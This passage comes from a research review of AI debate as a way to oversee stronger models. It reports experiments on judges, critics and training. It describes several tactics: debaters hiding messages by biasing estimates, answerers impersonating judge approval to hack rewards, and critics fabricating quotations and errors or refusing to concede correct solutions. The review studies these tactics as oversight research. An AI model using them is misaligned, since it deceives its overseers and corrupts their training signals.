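All these protocols aim for a correct verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can often win with many different sets of true statements, and can choose among them for another purpose. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, one side might choose to prove that it is with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The verdict would be right, but the judge would also form an opinion about the maintenance, which nobody had debated.

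In the form of doubly-efficient debate where Alice estimates probabilities, she can add a tiny amount to each honest estimate to convey one hidden message, or subtract it to convey another. If the amount is small enough, Bob, her opponent, has no grounds for disputing any single estimate, and her chance of winning hardly changes. The information leaked grows with the number of steps, so a long debate can reveal a lot.

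Their partial remedy lets Bob dispute the average error over the last W steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady bias, so the smallest bias he can detect shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √W. With W = 100, he can catch a bias one-tenth as large as with a single step. In their theorem, a debater with a detectable bias wins at most once in 150 debates, while an honest one arguing for a true claim wins at least three in five. But the judge has to check more steps, and the remedy covers only this way of hiding a message, so a debater can still choose evidence selectively, as in the bridge example.

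### When the judge is wrong

A debate can mislead even a perfectly rational judge if it is too short. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse debates in which each side may only reveal true facts and the judge updates correctly on each one. If each debater can reveal N facts and the answer depends on no more than N, either of them can show the judge everything relevant, and the correct answer wins. With fewer turns, it may not. For example, if the question is whether an odd number of 11 coins landed heads, and the debaters can reveal only ten coins between them, the judge ends up knowing no more about the answer than at the start.

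Real judges also make mistakes. Lechner and colleagues show that for some problems, if debaters would make at most d errors while learning from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of errors proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a model trained with k wrong labels can keep its errors to slightly more than k in the long run. The debate problems are specially constructed, so they don't predict how a real judge's mistakes would affect training, but they show that a low error rate in the judge does not guarantee a low error rate in the model.

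Irving and colleagues worried particularly about judges who already believe a false answer and won't give it up. They suggested that a majority vote of several judges might help. If seven judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 71 per cent of the time.

However, Voudouris and colleagues predicted in 2026 that shared biases would survive majority voting, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). That paper's own panels of identical AI judges behaved this way. Voudouris and colleagues leave open how much a more diverse jury would help, and whether jurors should discuss a case before voting. The problem may be worse in training than in a single debate, because rewarding debaters for winning encourages them to look for beliefs that most of the jury shares.

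### The safety-case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) works out what a developer would have to establish to base one on this kind of training:

- The model has become good at debate.
- A model that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The model will not become much less honest once it is in use.
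- The setting in which people use it can tolerate occasional errors.

The theorems mainly support the link between debating well and honesty, and only if the judge is sufficiently accurate and the arguments are sufficiently stable. Experiments are needed to test whether real judges and questions meet those conditions, and whether training produces strong debaters. Even a model that was honest throughout training might behave differently in situations that training did not cover. The sketch concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers would need much better ones before relying on it.

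## When does watching a debate help the judge?

In the first experiments with real judges, in 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not improve the judges' answers to hard reading-comprehension questions, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and Khan, Hughes and colleagues found it with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Kenton and colleagues got mixed results when they hid nothing from the judge.

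In all these experiments the debaters followed instructions to argue and were not trained on the verdicts. The judge also read the whole exchange, whereas in the theoretical protocols the judge usually rules on one disputed step. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this looser kind of debate.

### When the judge can't read the story

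Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Most of the 19 people who debated and judged were members of New York University's debate team. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, but a round of debate revealed at most about 2 per cent of a typical story. The judge chose when to stop, and received the score

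score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17, which is worth three more rounds but not four.

The comparison condition was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single debater, who defends the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. About half the errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the evidence, while about half the errors in debate happened because the honest debater missed an important point. More skilful debaters should therefore make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. However, when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the two conditions gave similar results.

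Khan and colleagues found a clear difference with language models after making them more persuasive. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and another copy of the model picked the most convincing one.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the extra persuasiveness helped the right answer more than the wrong one. With consultants, greater persuasiveness made verdicts less accurate.

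These gains depended on the verified quotations. As Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater who could invent passages could support a different account with them, and the judge would have no way to know. The debaters had also been trained in ways that favour honesty, which may have made them poor liars. Quotations can also make up for a judge's lack of access to a document, but they may do little for a judge who can't follow the reasoning.

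### When nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues addressed this by adding tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength judged. Debate beat consultancy, but consultancy is easy to beat, since a consultant that defends the wrong answer half the time will mislead a trusting judge half the time. A better test is whether the judge does better with a debate than by answering alone. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the results were:

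- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse with a debate.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

In another comparison, closer to what would happen in training, the consultant or one of the two debaters defended the model's own answer, which was right on 84 per cent of these questions. In consultancy, judges tended to accept that answer whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also some right ones.

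The judge's ability seems to matter more than the debaters'. In debates on the TruthfulQA question set, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that verdicts improved with the judge's general ability and hardly changed with the debaters'. Very weak judges may do better when the models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 per cent worse.

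### What the critic has to add

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict when debate will help. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out the rule that transforms one grid into another. A strong model, the answerer, wrote a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After two more rounds of argument, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the answerer defended its solution with no critic. Neither version forced a model to defend something it thought false.

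They scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge that accepts everything can look accurate when most solutions are right. F1 measures how well a judge identifies one class of solutions:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for right solutions and the F1 for wrong ones. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60 per cent. Its F1 is 120/160, or 0.75, for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

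A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added competition mathematics and gave the scores for each condition.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
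| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Debate significantly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. On mathematics, however, the gpt-oss judge did no better with a debate than with the solution alone (the "solution only" column), and the smallest Qwen judge did worse. Most of debate's apparent advantage on mathematics arose because consultancy led judges to accept wrong solutions.

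In the original experiment on code and puzzles, debate helped three of the five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held for those three. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was at most about a point better than the judge. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

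The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the transcripts behind correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. The three judges that gained from debate showed these signs in at least 91 per cent of debates. The gpt-oss judge showed them in 82 per cent of consultancies but only 31 per cent of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67 per cent of consultancies and 53 per cent of debates. These two judges tended to report that the critic disagreed without checking whether the critic was right.

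The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions failed together in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate them. In the follow-up post's results on code, the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because the critic makes mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. If so, the judge relies on the critic's accuracy without checking it, and would have little protection against a critic that had learned to mislead it.

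A reader of the post objected that the game is not really adversarial, since the critic may agree with the answerer and both can win. That is fair, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of an independent second opinion than for the value of competition. The same reader suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. In plain accuracy, the three gains on code and puzzles shrink from 14–16 points to 8–11, but they remain statistically significant. Giving the judge simpler instructions also halved the gain on code, to 7 points of macro-F1.

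Argument after the critic's first comment added almost nothing. Where debate helped in code and puzzles, judges who saw only the solution and that comment gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. The theoretical case for debate relies on long exchanges that reduce a hard question to an easy one, but these experiments provide no evidence that current models use long exchanges this way.

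### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge often has a view before the debate begins. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that the biases of human evaluators can cause systematic errors in this kind of supervision. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge's initial view. They divided 507 people among five conditions and chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well.

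For each topic, Carro and colleagues wrote one true and one false general belief, and ten narrower questions whose answers tend to follow from which belief a person holds. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to assume that US policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. About half the participants in each condition started with the true general belief and half with the false one. Participants answered a narrow question, read a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again, so the researchers could measure how many people the debates corrected and how many they misled.

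Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate (p = 0.028) but barely changed after consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The percentages imply only about 90 people in the debate condition, so the final score has a margin of error of around 10 points either way and is hard to distinguish from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The debate group also started well below 50 per cent, and if some people were guessing both times, part of the rise would have happened without the debate. However, two other groups that read debates before discussing them also improved, by 11 and 4 points, though neither gain was significant on its own.

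Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before and 58.4 per cent after, but p was 1.0 after correction for the number of tests. They note that the final score was close to that of people who answered the question they had read about, but the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The claim is unsupported, though a larger study might still find an effect.

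Language models gave inconsistent results as judges. Carro and colleagues tested them first without telling them what to believe, then after telling them to hold either the true or the false general belief.

| Judge | No assigned belief: before → after | Assigned belief: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4%* | 51.5 → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9% | 53.8 → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3% | 50.3 → 60.1%* |
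| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0% | 52.5 → 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0% | 52.3 → 50.8% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Claude Sonnet 4's drop without an assigned belief was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped significantly, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides facts the judge lacks. Most of these models could probably have answered correctly without the debate, so they had little to gain from it and could still be talked out of a right answer. That fits the earlier results with hidden stories, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same accuracy and moved in opposite directions. The results with assigned beliefs are harder to interpret, because the instructions told the models to answer from a given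 point of view but also to revise that view if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that didn't move may just have been following the instruction to keep its assigned view.

### Do several judges do better?

When Carro and colleagues combined human participants' answers by simple majority vote, the group decision was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Both gains were significant, but they came from reanalysing existing answers, not from a separate experiment. When groups of people instead discussed the question after reading the debate, their accuracy hardly changed.

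Panels of language models with assigned beliefs did not gain significantly from voting, and enlarging them from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. When all the judges on a panel were the same model, they tended to give in to the majority. With three judges and no consensus rule, a judge who alone was right switched 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a judge who alone was wrong.

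Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but not in panels of seven copies of one model. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from the mixture of models. The result still suggests that extra judges help only if they make different mistakes.

### Why a model judge matters for training

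People can't judge every practice debate, so the judge in training will usually be a model, as in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues. The results for model judges are therefore more relevant than those for people, but they are also less encouraging. People could still check a sample of verdicts or provide examples for training the judge. In their earlier study, Kenton and colleagues suspected that models judge debates poorly because their training mostly prepares them to answer questions directly, and suggested training them to judge.

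On code and puzzles, debate mainly helped the judge identify wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers is the more important error to fix, because it teaches a model bad reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. But rejection can do more harm than that under a recipe like DeepSeek's, which compares each answer with others in its group. If the judge rejects a right answer and accepts some of the others, the right answer has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely.

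These experiments also don't show how accurate a judge would remain if debaters learned from its verdicts. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results describe typical arguments, not the most misleading ones a debater might find. Choosing the most persuasive of several arguments roughly approximates training. This raised accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories, but picking the best of four made no significant difference across Kenton and colleagues' wider set of tasks.

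## Does training models to debate make their answers better?

Debaters in training learn to repeat whatever wins the verdict, which can be a trick as well as better evidence. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) say that Anthropic tried training debaters in 2023 but saw no significant gain in judges' accuracy. Their own paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reports a small gain.

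### An early gain for the judge

Arnesen and colleagues used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each defended an answer assigned in advance, one right and the other wrong. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, because the original agreed 72 per cent of the time with a consultant, a single model arguing for one answer without an opponent.

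At each turn, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the debate after each one and recorded r, the judge's average final confidence in that debater's side. The target for training was then

probability that speech 1 is better = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If the two speeches lead to confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, the target is 0.80. A narrow win therefore changes the debater less than a clear one.

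Training raised the model's win rate against its other versions from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories as before, while the consultants quoted fewer and repeated themselves more. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge did but agreed with it much less about the consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned the quirks of one judge.

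The reported p-value for the 4-point gain is below one in a million, which is too small to come from one debate on each of the 433 test questions. It was probably calculated by treating repeated debates on the same question as independent. There was also little sign that the debaters' replies to each other mattered. Across all stages of training, judges were right 77 per cent of the time after debates and 75 per cent after reading side-by-side speeches by two consultants who had not seen each other's.

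The researchers assigned the sides, so the debaters could learn to argue better but not to choose better answers, which are mainly what a developer wants from training a model by debate.

### Training an answerer against a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the answers directly in a 2026 experiment. An answerer and a critic competed for a weaker judge's votes on competition mathematics problems, with the answerer earning a reward of r and the critic earning 1 − r. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles with the same weights. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. Both players first reasoned privately, and the judge saw only what they wrote afterward.

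The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems itself. The answerer began slightly below that level and soon passed it. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model with the judge but no critic, which is ordinary RLAIF, and with the correct answers as the reward. At their best points in training, the models scored as follows on held-out problems:

- 72.6 per cent with the judge alone
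- 74.7 per cent with the judge and a critic
- 77.3 per cent with the correct answers

Using the unrounded scores, the critic recovered this share of the gap between the judge and the correct answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 0.45

The 45 per cent figure is rough, partly because the result with correct answers comes from a single run. The 95 per cent interval for debate extends down to 73.7, which would make the share only 23 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

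The two points matter less than what happened after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. A developer with no correct answers to check against would see only the rising reward and could not tell when to stop. With a critic, accuracy held steady from about 40 per cent of the way through training, so training for too long did little harm.

Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, which slowed training. Only half the practice went into writing solutions.

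### Measuring a judge that can fail in two directions

A judge can become too trusting or too suspicious, so Kenton and colleagues tracked it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let A and B be the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and C and D the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Then

MCC = (A × D − B × C) ÷ √((A + C)(A + B)(D + C)(D + B))

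A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right:

| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 0.53 |
| Too trusting | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.20 |
| Too suspicious | 21 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.21 |

The judge becomes too trusting when the answerer exploits its weaknesses and too suspicious when the critic does. Under reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of classification accuracy, fell steadily. It held up for much longer when training included a critic.

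A steady win rate doesn't show whether two players have stopped learning, because they may be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each answerer against slightly earlier and later critics. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of training and the answerer after about 40 per cent. The researchers saw no clear rock-paper-scissors cycling.

### What the players learned

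Without a critic, the answerer learned to add comments to its solutions that posed as approval from the judge or an opponent. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did 60 per cent of the way through. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. How many orders are possible for the remaining typing? The answerer said 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are left. It had assumed that letter 9 always comes next, but the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type it at any point among the remaining letters. If k of the first seven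 letters are left, there are k + 2 possibilities. Since k averages 3.5, the total is 128 × 5.5, or 704.

The model then wrote in its solution that "Bob can't find flaws" and predicted an "easy win". Bob was the experiment's name for the critic, but this run had no critic. The judge repeated the faulty steps and accepted the answer.

With a real critic in the game, the answerer stopped impersonating anyone, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some of the critic's objections were good. In one debate, the answerer had derived the minimum of an expression from a bound that no three positive numbers can reach. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked the objection and ruled against the answerer. Other objections were nitpicks, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and these rarely won a majority of the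 votes.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. Its usual instructions told it to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the answerer lost, so training overrode the instruction. A critic told to attack ended up behaving the same way.

A further experiment suggests why judge hacking spreads so easily. When trained on only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. For a model rewarded by the judge, the gap in reward between new and practised problems was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A trick learned on a few problems could therefore work on all of them.

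Simpler defences against hacking did not work. Hacking set in faster when the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. Requiring the answerer to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticism. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues' own summary of the work. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the answerer has to prepare for every possible attack.

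They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a larger penalty the further a critique went over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits kept accuracy stable, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

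A short word limit also restricts honest criticism. An error that takes 300 words to explain may go uncorrected because the critic has no room to explain it. The limit shortens both good and bad attacks, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling them apart.

Kenton and colleagues are willing to let the critic lie, comparing it to a "highly motivated defense attorney". They plan to use only the answerer's first solution after training, so a dishonest critic is still useful if it leads to better solutions. But the two roles share weights, so discarding the critic's text does not remove what the model learned while writing it.

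Rewarding the critic for the truth is difficult. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues kept the answerer fixed and used the correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could recognise more errors than it could get the judge to accept, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

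*RLAC* (2025) describes a different restraint for free-form writing tasks. The critic names one requirement that the generator's output probably fails, and an external validator checks only that requirement. Both the generator and the critic train on the result. If the validator is accurate, the critic gains nothing by claiming a flaw that isn't there, however forcefully it writes. The approach requires flaws that a validator can check one at a time. This is less demanding than requiring an exact checker for the whole task, but more demanding than relying on a general impression of quality.

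### Rebuttals and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then barely solve the problems itself and had to rely on the players' statements.

Without a critic, the answerer hacked the weakened judge faster than it had hacked the normal one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the answerer reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with a critic under the normal judge. The reply didn't improve results under the normal judge, because that judge's verdicts were already reliable.

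This finding differs from that of Elasky and colleagues, who studied debates on code and puzzles between models that hadn't been trained to debate. Removing later rounds from those debates had no measurable effect. A rebuttal may matter more once a critic has learned to bluff, because the answerer then has more false claims to expose. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two experiments also used different judges and tasks.

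The text of the debates was less encouraging than the scores. When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, claimed that the answerer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were mostly about copying mistakes. In the rebuttal, the answerer copied the bold type and capitals and added accusations against the critic. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading a rebuttal, so the extra turn helped even though neither player argued well.

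### When the instructions say to mislead

In another test, the answerer had instructions to solve the problem privately and then present a convincing wrong answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. One visible solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

Training reversed this, as the answerer came to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as under normal instructions. This is presumably because a correct solution usually wins the judge's votes more easily. The same happened without a critic, so the effect comes from the reward and not from debate in particular. Debate still gave higher peak accuracy than training without a critic, and a judge that was harder to fool.

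The critic, by contrast, invented arithmetic errors when instructed to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict, and training did not correct this. The judge's verdicts were worse as a result, although the answerer's accuracy still rose to about the usual level.

Kenton and colleagues call this a mild stress test. A model can easily learn to ignore an instruction when following it lowers its reward. A model that had learned a tendency to deceive in earlier training might keep it, or might show it only where it predicted it would not be caught. Kenton and colleagues leave such models to future work.

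### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues ran an experiment in 2026 that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. An open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played both answerer and critic on a standard set of competition mathematics problems. With the weaker of two judges, Llama 3.1 8B, training with debate gave more accurate answers than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on correct answers. This comparison comes from a single random seed.

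Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh and emotional language, and the weak judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In the version where the critic had the last turn, it would first agree that the solution looked right, then denounce it once the answerer could no longer respond. These attacks also swayed a judge that used the same model as the debaters, but more slowly.

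Answers can improve even when the judge is often wrong, because training compares each solution with its group. The suspicious judge in the table above accepts 30 per cent of right solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If half of a group of solutions are right, the average reward is 0.2, and right solutions average 0.1 above it. Training therefore makes right solutions more likely, even though the judge rejects 70 per cent of them. The improvement stops only when the judge accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate.

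This probably explains the result, but it also means the improvement is fragile. As the critic gets better at persuading the judge to reject everything, the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions shrinks towards zero. In the early DeepMind trials without word limits, accuracy collapsed. In Wells and colleagues' study, answers might also have got worse with longer training, or the cap on the length of every turn might have prevented that.

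### Does the critic have to learn?

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, looked for a cheaper way to study these questions. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker open model judged the results. The researchers then imitated training by choosing the solutions that scored best, without updating any weights.

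Suppose they draw n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keep the one the judge likes most. The solution ranked k-th from the bottom of the 50 is then chosen with probability

(k ÷ 50)^n − ((k − 1) ÷ 50)^n

With n = 1, every solution has a 2 per cent chance of being chosen, while with n = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18 per cent chance. Raising n separately for the answerer and the critic shows how much each contributes. For the critic, the ranking is reversed, because its task is to get the solution the lowest score.

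The study tested 28 questions drawn from programming contests, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean. Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points, but on the programming problems accuracy fell as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic reduced this hacking of the judge on the programming and Lean questions. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on Lean.

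However, choosing the most damaging critiques did not measurably improve the accuracy of the answers, and neither did choosing the best rebuttals. The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, because strong selection from a limited pool gives noisy results.

One possible reason, given in a follow-up comment on the work, is that even without selection, each solution's score was an average over many critiques, which removes much of the noise in a weak judge's opinions. Most of the benefit came from this averaging. Searching for the harshest critique helped noticeably only on programming problems with a rebuttal.

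Selection did help on some individual questions, where the stronger critic could calculate an example that a program would get wrong. One problem was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. The program used a formula that gives 6 for a centre with two points attached. One critique also gave 6 and so found no counterexample, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59 per cent. A stronger critique gave the true value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

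The researchers present the second critique as a success, but its calculation is also wrong. It takes one step to reach the first point, one to return and three more on average to reach the other, for a total of 5. The judge didn't catch the critic's false calculation, which led to the right verdict because the program was in fact faulty. If the program had been correct, the same kind of mistake would have led to a wrong verdict.

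The DeepMind results suggest instead that the critic must learn. In preliminary trials, separate from their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that training against a fixed critic did no better than training with no critic, and they conclude that the two players have to learn together. The results may conflict because Arcadia's method can only pick from solutions that the starting model already writes. A model in training can develop a new trick over many steps, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic would never adapt to it. This explanation is plausible but untested, though Arcadia plans to compare its method with full training.

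### A failed attempt at prover-estimator debate

The experiments so far used short debates in which the judge reads everything. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried the more elaborate prover-estimator protocol, which is designed to counter obfuscated arguments. In this protocol, an estimator gives a probability to each part of the prover's claim.

The experiment used multiple-choice questions about long stories, and each role had its own copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Stronger commercial models checked the final parts. The estimator learned from a penalty of (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave that a part was true, and y is 1 if the part was true and 0 if it was false. Always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25, so a useful estimator must average less than that. The prover learned through reinforcement learning.

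Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its penalty fluctuated without a clear downward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the starting model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters were also unstable. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the parts were barely related to the claim they came from, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

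Guan and Hou's experiment shows that this protocol is hard to train with small models, but it leaves open whether the protocol's incentives would work on a model able to follow them. Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than merely a matter of scale, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They updated the prover only once every five rounds, so a run of 100 rounds contains just 20 updates. They say in their abstract that the players learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that barely changed can't have learned much. They also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable checks among their limitations.

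### What might explain the different results

| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | How the debaters improved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | GPT-4 Turbo, trained to judge | Training on preferred speeches | Judge 4 points more accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Reinforcement learning | Better answers, stable with word limits |
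| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion | Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model | Reinforcement learning | Better answers, worse verdicts |
| Arcadia Alignment | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Several weaker open models | Selection only | A critic often helped, optimising it did not |
| Guan and Hou | Llama, 1 to 8 billion | GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 | Reinforcement learning for the prover | No clear learning |

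Judge strength is the best-supported explanation, because two teams varied it while keeping the debaters the same. Kenton and colleagues found that a weakened judge was easier to hack, and Wells and colleagues found that their critic took longer to mislead the stronger of two judges. But a strong judge is not enough, since Guan and Hou had one and their players still failed to learn.

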